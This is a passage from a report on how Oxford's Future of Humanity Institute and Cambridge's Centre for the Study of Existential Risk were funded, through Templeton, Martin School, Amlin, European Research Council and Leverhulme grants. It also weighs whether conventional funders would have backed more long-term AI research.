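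CSER's project page lists many more outputs, including a bibliography of existential risk research that the team updates each month. Far too many papers appear for one person to read, so the team divided the work of checking abstracts among volunteers and trained software to do part of it. In the first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts.

Not everything on that page can be credited to Templeton. The list includes papers on preventing supervolcanic eruptions, climate resilience in Korean cities and language barriers in science. Tatsuya Amano, who co-wrote the paper on language barriers, seems to be the tipping-points researcher whose salary, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from another funder. The page is a good guide to the research associated with the project, but the foundation's list of eight is a safer minimum for what the grant produced.

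The money also paid for meetings, including the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CCCR 2016* also thanks the Future of Life Institute and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation for supporting that conference. A second conference followed at Jesus College in April 2018, according to the centre's *CCCR 2018*. Price thought this kind of work was his main contribution. He told the foundation's interviewer that he was no specialist in AI or biology and described his role as "academic engineering", by which he meant building the communities of researchers that the problems would need.

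CSER kept using the project's name after the grant's listed term. *Horizon-scanning and Foresight Research Associate* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2018) advertised for another horizon-scanning researcher, with a closing date two weeks before the term ended. In 2019, during the fourteen-month gap between the two Templeton grants, CSER was recruiting for responsible innovation (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2019). Either the foundation let CSER spend the money late or other donors had taken over some of the costs.

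### A Science of Global Risk

The second grant, number 0367, ran from December 2019 to November 2022 under Martin Rees. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* records the amount as $1,606,435, about 40% less than the first grant provided over the same length of time. The description calls the larger first project, Managing Extreme Technological Risk, a "pilot project".

The new project had three strands. In the first, researchers would develop tools to forecast global risks and model how one affects another, since a pandemic, for example, might disrupt food supplies. In the second, they would write practical policy proposals with the people who might use them. In the third, they would enlarge the community of officials, companies and other groups that used the research. Cambridge promised academic papers, policy reports, two books and work for the media.

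CSER's hiring reflected the shift in emphasis from studying risks towards getting people to act on them. The centre's early 2020 progress report names three recruits. Lara Mani, a geoscientist who had developed video games to teach people about volcanoes in the Eastern Caribbean, would study which ways of communicating risk are effective. Clarissa Rios Rojas, a molecular biologist with experience in security policy, would work on public policy. Catherine Richards, an engineer, became Rees's part-time research assistant.

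The second project's outputs reflect its researchers' backgrounds. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists them on its project page. Mani was lead author of an evaluation of the public information campaign during the 2020–21 eruption of La Soufrière on St Vincent. Richards and others wrote about mass hunger under runaway global warming, and Rios Rojas led a report on how science could inform the governance of catastrophic risks. Other papers cover asteroid impacts, respiratory viruses and growing the edible algae spirulina in Iceland. The foundation lists only three outputs, on climate change, population and the use of AI in agriculture.

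### From loss of control to malicious use

AI was much less prominent in the 2019 description than in the 2015 one. In 2015 it was one of two examples of technologies that might soon threaten humanity, and the only one described as having a distinctive danger, which was that people might lose control of it. In 2019 the examples of global risks were pandemics, biodiversity loss and "the malicious use of artificial intelligence".

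Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance to automate computer attacks or spread false information. It doesn't require a system that matches human abilities, whereas losing control of AI threatens humanity only if the system is extremely capable. By the definition used here, the first grant clearly included long-term AI research, but the description of the second didn't require any.

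Cambridge was still interested in advanced AI. By 2019 CSER had reorganised, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had moved to lead a joint programme with CFI on the future of AI. In early 2020 he and a colleague used a separate grant to recruit a researcher on "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Because other money was available for that subject, CSER had less need to include it in a Templeton bid.

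The wording may also reflect CSER's recent publications. Its *Six Month Report* (2018) lists a publication on the malicious use of AI among its "landmark" work, and says that it attracted worldwide media coverage and interest from policymakers. A project that aimed to influence policy had good reason to mention a danger that ministers already recognised.

Even the first project's three-year grant covered much besides AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the foundation's interviewer that the AI of the time could not cause a catastrophe, and that hardly any experts expected general AI in less than 20 years. Price, who said he was a philosopher and not an expert, guessed that the chance of an existential disaster from AI this century was between zero and 10%, and gave the same range for synthetic biology. People with these views would naturally spread the money over several dangers.

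### Earlier Templeton money

Rees and Price were both known to the Templeton charities before they founded CSER. In April 2011 Rees won the Templeton Prize, worth £1 million. The John Templeton Foundation's announcement (2011) focused mainly on his work in cosmology, but it also mentioned his warnings about the present century and cited *Our Final Century?*, in which he gave civilisation no better than even odds of reaching 2100 without a severe setback. The prize was a personal award, not a research grant, but it shows that people at one Templeton charity knew and admired his views on catastrophe four years before another paid for research on the subject.

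Price's connection to Templeton was a research grant. In November 2011, the Sydney Centre for the Foundations of Science announced that Price and three colleagues had won a little over $1.5 million from Templeton for a three-year project on time (SCFS, 2011). The grant would pay for four full-time researchers in Sydney, a programme of small grants, and conferences in Sydney, Cambridge and Cape Town. The University of Sydney's *Centre for Time* dates the award to 2012 and names John Templeton as the source. The dates probably differ because the work started some time after the decision.

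According to the John Templeton Foundation, Price's team on the time project wanted to establish which questions about time belonged to which discipline and which needed several at once, and to bring specialists together to set an agenda for future research. Managing Extreme Technological Risk, the Cambridge project, applied much the same plan to catastrophe. Price had therefore already run this type of project with John Templeton Foundation money when he came to the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

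### The argument over taking it

Rees's prize caused a public row. Some scientists objected that Templeton money brings religion into science, where it does not belong. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, told Connor that in science "faith is a vice". In *Martin Rees nabs Templeton I respond in the Guardian* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), he dismissed talk of change at Templeton as cosmetic and accused the foundation of "diluting science" with faith. Chemistry World reported that other scientists saw the prize as an attempt to buy respectability through famous names. Richard Dawkins said that the prize would look great on Templeton's CV and "not so good on Martin's".

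Rees replied that the foundation supported worthwhile research at Cambridge and many other places. He added that he had no religious beliefs, so by choosing him the judges had shown they were "not too narrow in their sympathies".

All of this happened before CSER existed, and it concerned the other Templeton charity. There is little evidence to support the same complaint about CSER. Religion and spirituality do not appear in either grant description, or in the titles and abstracts that the foundation lists. A secular funder could have paid for the same papers on biotechnology patents or volcanic eruptions.

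The complaint about reputation is harder to answer. The quality of CSER's work is no defence, because a charity that wanted to look respectable would have good reason to fund strong secular research under a former president of the Royal Society. The World Charity Foundation did get publicity from its grants, featuring Rees, Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes in its "Stories of Impact" video series and later putting Rees and Mani on a podcast about existential risk. But if this association did any harm, it was to the public's idea of how science relates to religion, which is no reason to distrust CSER's findings on catastrophic risks.

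### Templeton grants in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether any Templeton charity still funds long-term AI research. Known recent awards are closer to the physics grants of a decade earlier. In 2025 the World Charity Foundation gave the University of Oxford's Faculty of Theology and Religion what the university called a major grant to study how quantum mechanics shapes people's view of the world (University of Oxford, 2025). The John Templeton Foundation is providing £3 million for research on the foundations of quantum physics (University of Bristol, *John Templeton Foundation Research Grant*). There may be other awards for AI research, since the World Charity Foundation alone has made hundreds of grants.

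## University benefactions, a research council and an insurer

FHI never won a conventional grant on the scale of the one that created CFI. It funded its first decade with a share of a university benefaction, a contract with an insurer, private gifts and some European research money. CSER applied for European money but did not get it. Its funding became fairly stable only in 2019, when a Cambridge trust and several donors agreed to support it for five years.

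### How James Martin's gift reached FHI

A benefactor agrees on a broad purpose with a university, which then manages and allocates the money. An academic who wants a share has to persuade the donor beforehand or the university afterwards, usually without the outside reviewers who judge research council applications. This arrangement suited FHI. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline, and FHI had none of these at first.

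Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, writes that Bostrom heard about Martin's planned gift through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement. The story of the donors' dinner is less certain. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and he says there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013, so only second-hand accounts of it remain.

The Martin School gave FHI a grant for several years and then extended it, for a total of £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years, but by its own count it produced 40 journal papers, five books, and dozens of chapters and shorter articles between November 2005 and July 2007.

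The School's second round of funding provided £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, about twice as much per year as the first, and a private donor added £225,000. The two rounds together came to £2.5 million, less than 4% of what Martin gave Oxford.

The second round had the very broad purpose of studying long-range technological change and its possible effects on society. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used it to develop a new way of estimating which jobs machines could take over. This led to their claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation, which Sandberg calls widely cited and widely misunderstood. He also says the programme developed in unexpected directions. A project grant with fixed outputs would probably have left less room for that.

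The money was still temporary, and FHI had to go back to the School whenever a term of funding ended. Even if a benefaction's capital stays with a university permanently, a small institute within the university may own none of it.

### What Amlin paid for

A company that sponsors university research usually chooses the question and expects useful results by a set date. Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) describes a three-year project, directed by Bostrom, with three full-time researchers and a project leader. The insurer Amlin paid £0.9 million, about £300,000 a year, which was more than FHI had received annually from the School's first grant.

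FHI was relying on the insurance work to keep important researchers and its core staff, because one of its grants had ended and it had failed to win a replacement. It also hoped that good research on a mainstream risk would lend credibility to its more speculative work.

Amlin feared that the industry's shared models could cause a crisis like the one in 2007–8. Suppose that each of ten insurers has a 5% chance of badly underestimating its losses from a major hurricane. If their models go wrong independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 5%. Real models are never fully independent, since their builders study the same records of past storms, but an industry may still be safer with several mediocre models than with one good one.

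The researchers also looked at the people who use the models, including their cognitive biases and their trust in assumptions that may stop being true as the world changes. Oxford Martin School (2014) reports that the programme's first conference, in February 2014, brought together experts in ecology, psychology, economics and catastrophe modelling. They discussed how a system can collapse even when each of its parts is robust. Amlin and FHI held a briefing in London that November. *Assessing the dangers inherent in systemic risk modelling* (Oxford Martin School, 2014) describes it as the launch of a new initiative within the collaboration.

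A white paper followed a year later, subtitled "Did your model tell you all models are wrong?" According to Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015), 30 academics and practitioners contributed to it voluntarily, including regulators, brokers and companies that sell catastrophe models, so Amlin's funding also attracted unpaid work from the rest of the industry. Simon Beale, Amlin's chief underwriting officer, had said at the start that the insurer looked forward to sharing the findings, which makes sense because a warning about a shared danger is of little use unless competitors hear it too.

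Insurance was new to some of the researchers. Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training, had known nothing about it until a couple of years earlier, according to *Computer models*, MS Amlin's own account. FHI already had one connection to the industry through its research associate Peter Taylor, who had started the Lighthill Risk Network to bring scientific expertise on risk to insurers. Sandberg believes that the Amlin project was the Oxford philosophy department's first collaboration with industry. FHI later passed the research on to a collaboration with the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford.

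### European money, won and lost

The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and examined the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. FHI and the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics at Oxford took the part on cognitive enhancement, meaning attempts to improve abilities such as memory and attention. Researchers on this kind of grant have to produce "deliverables", outputs they promised in advance. Sandberg recalls that the team tried to produce these while protecting some time for the questions that interested it more.

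In January 2013 FHI and CSER applied to the European Research Council for a much larger grant, for a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". It was their first joint application, which Price had suggested to FHI after CSER's public launch the previous November. Price, Rees and Bostrom led the bid with the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. If the bid had succeeded, it would have paid for CSER's entire first research programme, lasting five years, and the centre expected to hire a full team in spring 2014.

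The bid passed the first two rounds of assessment, and the applicants expected a final decision at the end of 2013. It was ranked highly but refused, according to CSER's own update on its funding. The high ranking is therefore the applicants' description, but it is plausible for a bid that had passed two rounds. They had considered the bid a long shot, since they were asking for a lot of money for a subject that was not a traditional discipline. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council that autumn was also ranked highly but not funded.

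The refusal delayed CSER by about a year and a half, since its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015. The bid was still partly useful, because it had brought Dasgupta into the group, and he later advised one of the Templeton-funded subprojects. The applicants also planned to take their research programme to foundations.

Bostrom was more successful in the council's 2014 call for Advanced Grants, which are five-year awards for established research leaders (University of Oxford, *Multi-million pound European grants for four ‘excellent research leaders’ at Oxford*). The success rate was 11% in the 2025 round (University of Oxford, *Oxford academics awarded European Research Council Advanced Grants*, 2025) and 9.6% in the next (University of Oxford, *Fourteen Oxford academics awarded major European Research Council Advanced Grants*, 2026).

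The Oxford Martin School announced Bostrom's award in August 2015 in *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats*. The exact sum was €2,066,976, about £1.5 million at the time, for the five years from October 2015, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *Project "UnPrEDICT" data sheet*, a copy of the European Commission's public data. The project's official title refers to "Environmental Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats", but the Future of Humanity Institute wrote "Ethical Decisions" when it announced the grant.

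The project challenged the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from a possibly catastrophic technology until scientists know more about it. The proposal, reproduced in the Commission's research database, CORDIS, makes two objections. One is that the research needed to settle the question can itself be dangerous. To find out how a virus might become more infectious, for example, scientists may have to create a more infectious virus. The other is that many decisions depend less on scientific facts than on moral questions that more science would not answer, such as how much present people owe to future generations.

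Bostrom's team planned to begin with moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when one doesn't know which moral theory is right. The team would borrow from voting theory. Very roughly, someone who is 60% confident in one theory and 40% confident in another could give them votes in those proportions, instead of always following the first. The result would then depend heavily on the rules for combining the votes, as in a parliament.

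The team would then add ways to deal with ignorance about facts. One problem is "anthropic shadow". People can only look back on a history that humanity survived, so their records will never show a human extinction, however likely one was. The absence of past extinctions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and the same bias may affect estimates of the risk of nuclear war. Another problem is information hazards, which are true information that could do harm if it spread, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

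Finally, the researchers would derive practical rules by testing these ideas on geoengineering, machine intelligence, and biotechnology that could serve good or bad purposes. The council allowed some changes to this plan. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, information hazards replaced geoengineering as a case study. The reporting period ends in March 2021, six months after the original end date, so the team apparently got an extension.

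CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution* page lists 14 publications from the grant. One is Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which argues that there may be some level of technology at which a civilisation is almost certain to be devastated unless it has the right kind of global coordination. Others are about AI, biological risks and the natural rate of human extinction. The 2020 data sheet from Opendata, web and dolomites also credited the grant with a paper on whether advanced aliens might be lying dormant until the universe cools, but CORDIS no longer lists that paper.

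The progress report is less informative about what the team finished. It covers a period up to March 2021 but describes a workshop in mid-2020 as a future event, so most of the text presumably dates from earlier. In it, the team also promises a computer model of how people make decisions about new technology and a conference on information hazards, but neither the report nor the publication list shows whether the team delivered them.

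### A Leverhulme grant for population ethics

The Leverhulme Trust supported a project at FHI that was separate from its large award for CFI. The website Population Ethics describes the project as organised by FHI with the Trust's support, and Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy also names the Trust as the project's sponsor. The philosopher Hilary Greaves directed the project, and Bostrom was on the team. Neither page gives a sum or a starting date. The website mentions *Superintelligence* among Bostrom's books, so the project was still running in 2014 or later.

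Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. For example, one world might have a billion people whose lives each have a value of 10, and another might have ten billion people whose lives each have a value of 2. The second world is better on the "total" view, because its lives add up to 20 billion instead of 10 billion, but the first is better on the "average" view. Many philosophers dislike both views and have proposed others, but several mathematical proofs show that no ranking can satisfy every condition that seems reasonable.

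The website mentions climate policy and healthcare as practical reasons to care about this question. It is just as important for existential risk, because anyone who thinks human extinction would be especially bad because so many future people would never live is relying on a view about the value of extra lives. The project was therefore close to FHI's central concerns, but it was ordinary moral philosophy, and a general research trust could fund it without taking a position on AI.

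### FHI's income from 2005 to 2016

In a footnote to his final report, Sandberg says that between 2005 and 2016 FHI received 60% of its funding from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The footnote also gives sums against which these percentages can be checked. He doesn't make clear whether the £760,000 he records from private individuals includes the £225,000 gift that accompanied the School's second round, so the table shows both possibilities.

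| Source | Amount | Share if the £760,000 includes the £225,000 | Share if the £225,000 is extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School | £2.5 million | 60% | 57% |
| Amlin | £0.9 million | 22% | 21% |
| Private donors | £760,000 or £985,000 | 18% | 22% |
| Total | £4.16 million or £4.39 million | 100% | 100% |

Either way, the stated split is right to the nearest ten percentage points. The total also shows how small FHI was, since £4.2 million to £4.4 million over about eleven years averages less than £400,000 a year. By early 2017 its income was about £1 million a year.

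However, the split has no entry for ENHANCE, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust or the Future of Life Institute, although Sandberg himself says that FHI researchers received $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round. He most likely meant the footnote to cover the money FHI relied on before it became well known. He attached it to a sentence about how funding rose after *Superintelligence*, and the main text then goes through the newer grants one by one. Most of the European Research Council's money also arrived after 2016. If FHI spent it evenly, it had used only a quarter by the end of that year.

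Timing can't explain why ENHANCE, which ended in 2008, is missing, and it may not explain why the population ethics grant is missing either. Perhaps Sandberg counted only the institute's core funding and left out grants for particular projects. FHI shared ENHANCE with the Uehiro Centre, and Greaves was the principal investigator on population ethics, so the university may have kept both grants in separate accounts.

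By 2017 the 60/20/20 split was certainly out of date. In March of that year, Open Philanthropy listed the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust among the current funders of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI also wrote of "the large block academic grants that provide much of our funding".

The omissions considerably change the Martin School's share but have less effect on the balance between conventional and mission-aligned money. On the footnote's figures, the Martin School and Amlin together provided about 80% of the funding. Adding the full value of the European Research Council's grant (about £1.5 million) and the Future of Life Institute's (about £1.2 million) reduces the Martin School's share to a little over a third, but conventional funders as a group still account for about 70%. Including ENHANCE and the population ethics grant would raise the conventional share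 by an unknown amount. This calculation overstates funding up to 2015, because it counts awards that FHI mostly spent later, but it gives a better idea of who was paying for the institute by the end of the period.

### CSER's five-year settlement

In 2019 CSER said that the Isaac Newton Trust's grant, the matching funds and the centre's other new or renewed support together marked its shift from a "start-up" to an established part of the university.

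In a matching arrangement, one funder gives money alongside other donors, often pound for pound. The first funder gets more research for its contribution, and the other donors can see their gifts as helping to secure a larger sum. The centre, however, has to find the other donors and keep them. CSER did not publish the amount of the Trust's grant, the ratio of the match or the name of any matching donor. It thanked ten backers by name, along with "other generous benefactors", but some of them may have given money for other purposes.

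Three of the ten funders, the Future of Life Institute Fund, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are mission-aligned because they support work on existential risk. Luke Ding, a private donor with links to effective altruism, is probably a fourth. Much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, so the centre was still partly relying on him.

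The Isaac Newton Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation are conventional funders, and so is the Blavatnik Family Foundation, which gives to science, education and culture in general. The Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment is harder to classify because it has a specific cause, the environment, which was already one of CSER's subjects before AI became prominent. This report counts it as conventional because reducing risks from AI is not among its purposes, though it may well share CSER's worries about climate change.

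The other two backers were the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, a family charity, and Ahren Innovation Capital, an investment firm. Neither exists to reduce existential risk, so both are conventional funders when judged by their purpose. Personal concern about that risk could still have motivated either gift, and this is hard to rule out when a family or a few partners control the money.

Six of the ten named backers are therefore conventional, but their share of the money is unclear because hardly any sums are public. Templeton's second grant was about $1.6 million, and the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* says the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CSER more than $200,000 by June 2022. One large gift from any of the other eight could change that share completely.

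The five years ended in 2024. CSER is still open, and the public can now donate to it by card or direct debit through the University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

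## Why these funders agreed

A research trust, a Templeton charity, a European research council and an insurer all paid for work at the three centres, although none of them had set out to reduce risks from AI. This record suggests that the field may have missed a lot of money simply because so few people applied for it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Conventional funders had no objection to the subject.
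- The successful bids won on academic merit.
- Researchers at other universities could have made similar bids.
- Therefore, conventional funders would have paid for more long-term AI research if academics had offered it to them as ordinary research proposals.

An ordinary proposal here has a defined question, a method, named investigators and a list of outputs. Whether conventional funders would generally support such proposals would have mattered to a mission-aligned donor in 2013. If they would, the donor could have produced far more research by paying people to write applications than by paying for the research directly. Otherwise, the grants to Oxford and Cambridge were exceptions, and donors who worried about AI had to fund most of the field themselves.

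### Did funders object to the subject?

The Templeton grants suggest that an unfamiliar and rather alarming subject could attract a funder. In its description of the first grant, the Templeton World Charity Foundation cites the lack of "serious scientific attention" to extreme technological risks as a reason to study them. In 2019 the foundation paid for a second project to build on what it called the success of the first.

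The European Research Council also knew about Bostrom's interests when it funded him. The title of his grant mentions catastrophic threats, and the Future of Humanity Institute announced that the money was to "continue their work on existential risk and crucial considerations". Crucial considerations are ideas that could overturn a person's whole set of priorities.

Reviewers rarely admit hostility to a subject, so it is hard to detect. A reviewer who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can write instead that the methods are vague or that the applicants lack experience. Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics "once elicited sneers of derision", and that AI practitioners doubted whether AI safety contained any real science. Research councils choose their reviewers from the same academic communities.

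The refused European bid for "A New Science of Existential Risk" is some reassurance on this point. It passed two rounds of assessment, and reviewers who found the subject ridiculous would probably have stopped it sooner. It also seems to have faced very long odds, because it was probably for a Synergy Grant, a European Research Council scheme for small groups of leading researchers. According to Agence Europe's *ERC continues pilot initiative on synergies* (2013), the council chose 13 projects from 450 in that year's call, a success rate of 2.9%. The European Commission (2013) put the average award at €11.5 million over six years, for teams of two to four researchers. The Cambridge and Oxford bid had four leaders, who expected an answer in the month when the council announced its winners. That the bid was for this scheme is still an inference, and CSER's plan for a five-year programme fits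 it less well.

If the bid was for a Synergy Grant, its failure is very weak evidence of hostility. A bid with five times the average chance of success would still have failed about 86% of the time. But the low success rate also limits how much comfort the applicants could take from their high ranking, because in such a close contest, a reviewer who had no objection to research on existential risk but slightly preferred a more familiar subject could have changed the outcome.

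Probably none of these funders ruled the subject out. It is much less certain whether they treated it as favourably as other subjects.

### Did the bids win on academic merit?

CFI won an open competition, and Bostrom won a European grant awarded by academic panels. Both results suggest merit, but reviewers judge the applicants as well as the plan, and some of these applicants were famous. Rees was a former president of the Royal Society, and Price held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. CSER itself had almost no research to show, and in April 2014 its top priority was still to find enough money to start its research programmes.

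In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016) wrote that the centre's first successful grants had a "heavy philosophy and social science component". He attributed this partly to its "initial reputational resources, leadership, and opportunities". The centre wanted to move towards the sciences and technology as it gained expertise there.

A defender of the argument can reply that past work is a legitimate part of academic merit, since it is one of the better guides to whether people will finish what they propose. Fame was also not enough, since the European bid was refused even though Rees, Price, Bostrom and the economist Partha Dasgupta were behind it. By 2019 the Templeton World Charity Foundation could judge CSER by three years of work, and it funded a second project, though with less money.

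This reply makes the premise more plausible but weakens the conclusion. If even a strong plan needed a famous person to get serious attention, most universities could not have repeated Cambridge's success, however well they wrote their proposals.

### Could other universities have made similar bids?

There were more willing researchers than posts. The best evidence is Beckstead (2014), *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, an interview about the finances of FHI and CSER. About a year and a half before the interview, FHI had advertised a position and found four highly qualified people it would have liked to employ, but it could afford only one. Beckstead worked at FHI and warned readers that he might have asked easy questions, but most of the answers are plain facts about budgets and staff.

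The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call gives a similar impression on a larger scale, since most applicants won nothing. Some could presumably have rewritten their proposals for a research council. But the institute had announced money specifically for AI safety, and many applicants may never have thought about the subject before they saw the call.

People who could lead a centre were scarce. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that CSER would need about £5 million to do the research proposed in its large, rejected bid, including funding for a full-time director and eight or nine postdoctoral researchers. He expected finding the director to be a significant hurdle and finding the last four or five researchers to be a moderate one. A second or third new centre would have had to look for the same people. The CFI bid had already brought together the field's main groups.

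Smaller projects were easier to copy. Beckstead records that by April 2014 FHI had won the Leverhulme grant for population ethics, which would pay for the philosopher Toby Ord, part of Hilary Greaves's time and one new researcher. Any British philosophy department could have proposed a similar project without a famous founder or a new institute. The argument is therefore more convincing for projects of two or three people than for centres. But such projects tend to address questions related to AI, such as the value of future lives, rather than AI itself.

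### Five explanations compared

Several other possible explanations for the grants can be checked against the individual cases. In the table, a refusal fits an explanation if the bid lacked the feature that supposedly led to success.

| Explanation | Cases it fits | Cases it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An open call that rewarded unusual subjects | CFI | Martin School and Templeton money, with no such call known; the refused European bid, if it was for a Synergy Grant |
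| Eminent applicants | CFI; both Templeton grants; Bostrom's European grant | FHI's first Martin money, when Bostrom was little known; the refused European bid |
| Broad framing that paired opportunities with risks | CFI; the refused European bid, judging by its title | Both Templeton grants and Bostrom's European grant, which stressed danger |
| Publicity in 2014 and 2015 | CFI; Bostrom's European grant; the refused European bid, which came too early | FHI's money from Martin and Amlin; population ethics; perhaps the first Templeton grant |
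| The funder's earlier ties | Both Templeton grants; the Martin School's second round; the refused European bid, with no known tie | CFI; Bostrom's European grant |

The Leverhulme Trust's open call largely explains why it funded CFI. The Trust had asked for unusual, interdisciplinary bids, so it was an advantage that CFI's subject belonged to no single department. But Synergy Grants were also meant to support interdisciplinary research with uncertain results. If the 2013 bid was for one of those grants, the applicants had already been turned down in a call that suited their subject.

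CFI's broad framing came partly from its tone. Price, as quoted by Ó hÉigeartaigh, spoke of the challenge of making "good use of its opportunities", whereas CSER's founders had talked mainly about catastrophe. This tone probably reassured Leverhulme, a general research trust. Templeton clearly didn't require it, since the description of the first Templeton project is almost entirely about danger.

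Publicity is the hardest explanation to test because so much happened at once. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Musk's gift followed in January 2015, a month after the Leverhulme call opened, so Cambridge's bid competed in a year when AI risk was constantly in the news. The Templeton case looks different, because in April 2014 CSER was already preparing a £1.5 million application to an unnamed "major foundation". It planned to submit the application in late May and expected an answer that November.

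That application may well have been the one Templeton accepted. The application and the grant were both for three years. CSER wanted the money for a "pilot phase" with four postdoctoral researchers and a director, while the Templeton grant paid for a "pilot project" with five postdoctoral researchers. At the exchange rate in the interview, the grant was worth about £1.6 million. If it was the same bid, CSER had planned it before most of the publicity, although the news could still have influenced the foundation while it was deciding. Rees's Templeton Prize and Price's earlier grant for research on time are a simpler explanation for why Templeton in particular was receptive.

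The two European bids are the most informative to compare, because they went to the same funder and both involved Bostrom. The council rejected the first, which sought a large sum for a new science under four leaders. It then gave Bostrom €2 million, announced by the Oxford Martin School in 2015, for work on decisions under uncertainty. By then Bostrom was much better known, but the second bid was also smaller, had a single leader, and dealt with a problem that philosophers already recognised. Two decisions are too few to establish which of these differences mattered, but the council was willing to fund research on catastrophic threats in at least one form.

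### Sandberg's opposing account

Sandberg is much less hopeful about academic funders. He says they look for prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and he finds it surprising that FHI ever existed because it began with none of these. He gives most of the credit to James Martin.

FHI's early researchers felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, meaning ones that scholars in established disciplines would recognise as their kind of work. The pressure affected hiring too, because academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. On this view, researchers may have to change the question itself, not just how they present it, before a funder will pay for the work.

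This account fits the two European decisions better than any of the five explanations alone. A "new science" belonged to no existing discipline and had no track record, and CSER had no research team. Bostrom's later project had a clear goal of improving on the precautionary principle and a director with a long list of publications.

The Leverhulme competition is the obvious exception to Sandberg's account of what academic funders usually prefer. CFI had prestige, but it was new, covered several disciplines and had a very broad aim, and the Trust had asked for something like that. A call that deliberately reversed the usual preferences does not refute Sandberg, but it does make his account a poor guide to the largest conventional grant in the field.

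According to Beckstead, FHI was spending about £700,000 a year by 2014, and more than 80% of its funding came from industry and academic funders. This is surprising, because academic funders supposedly disliked its subject. But nearly all of this money came through two large projects, which from their dates must have been the Martin School's programme on future technology and the Amlin collaboration. Neither funder was a research council comparing Bostrom's ideas with proposals from chemists and historians. The Martin School already knew FHI, and Amlin wanted help with insurance models.

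Sandberg is not a neutral witness, since he was writing after FHI's long conflict with its faculty and had reason to see academic institutions as an obstacle. His description of funders is still plausible, because it agrees with the known refusals and with what CSER's director wrote about the centre's early grants. It suggests that conventional funders would have paid for more research on related questions, and perhaps for fewer of the projects the centres most wanted.

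### Who paid for the bids

Grant applications take months of skilled work, which someone has to pay for before the grant arrives. At the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), mission-aligned donors paid for it. In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that Tallinn had given £60,000 in seed funding, which covered part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, travel, some administration, a website and workshops. Another £24,000 allowed him to move to Cambridge and work on the centre four days a week. The £24,000 may include the gifts from Wage and Elenowitz, which CSER had earmarked partly for grant-writing.

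He put Tallinn's contribution at about $100,000 at the time, but Popular Science later reported nearly $200,000. The magazine may have included money that Tallinn promised or gave afterwards.

The later funding, £10 million for CFI and roughly £1.8 million from the first Templeton grant, was about 140 times the total of Tallinn's £60,000 and the further £24,000. Even if Tallinn gave twice the amount that Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned, the later funding would be about 80 times as much. CRASSH, which hosted CSER, credits Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work the early donations paid for, with securing CSER's funding and helping to develop CFI.

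The bids relied on a lot of help besides donations, so this ratio does not measure the return on a donation. Price and Rees had other full-time commitments and gave CSER their time and reputation. CRASSH lent part of an administrator's time. Ó hÉigeartaigh had learned the job at FHI, where conventional funders paid for most of the work. The ratio also leaves out every group that spent seed money on applications and won nothing.

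Besides paying for writing, private money could help CSER secure larger grants. In 2014 a foundation that typically paid half the cost of a project had expressed interest in CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh planned to count the seed money and other gifts towards the other half of the first year's cost, and he thought this might be the quickest way to launch the centre. In 2016 he was still asking for "leverage" funds, which CSER could commit to a project to improve its chance of winning a larger grant. The Isaac Newton Trust's matched grant to CSER worked on the same principle.

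Unrestricted gifts also let institutes keep researchers who might otherwise leave before their next grant arrived. In 2014 FHI had about £100,000 in reserves and general funds, and it had recently used some of its reserves to pay two researchers who were waiting for their next institutional funding. Most of CSER's grants did not allow it to hire administrators or fundraisers, so conventional funding paid for research but left the centre short of staff to raise more money.

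University charges were another reason to value private donations. A researcher cost FHI about £55,000 a year with basic expenses, or about £77,000 with travel, workshops and a share of administration. Research council grants had to cover the university's full economic costs, which made the same researcher considerably more expensive. FHI could usually get this requirement waived for posts that philanthropists funded.

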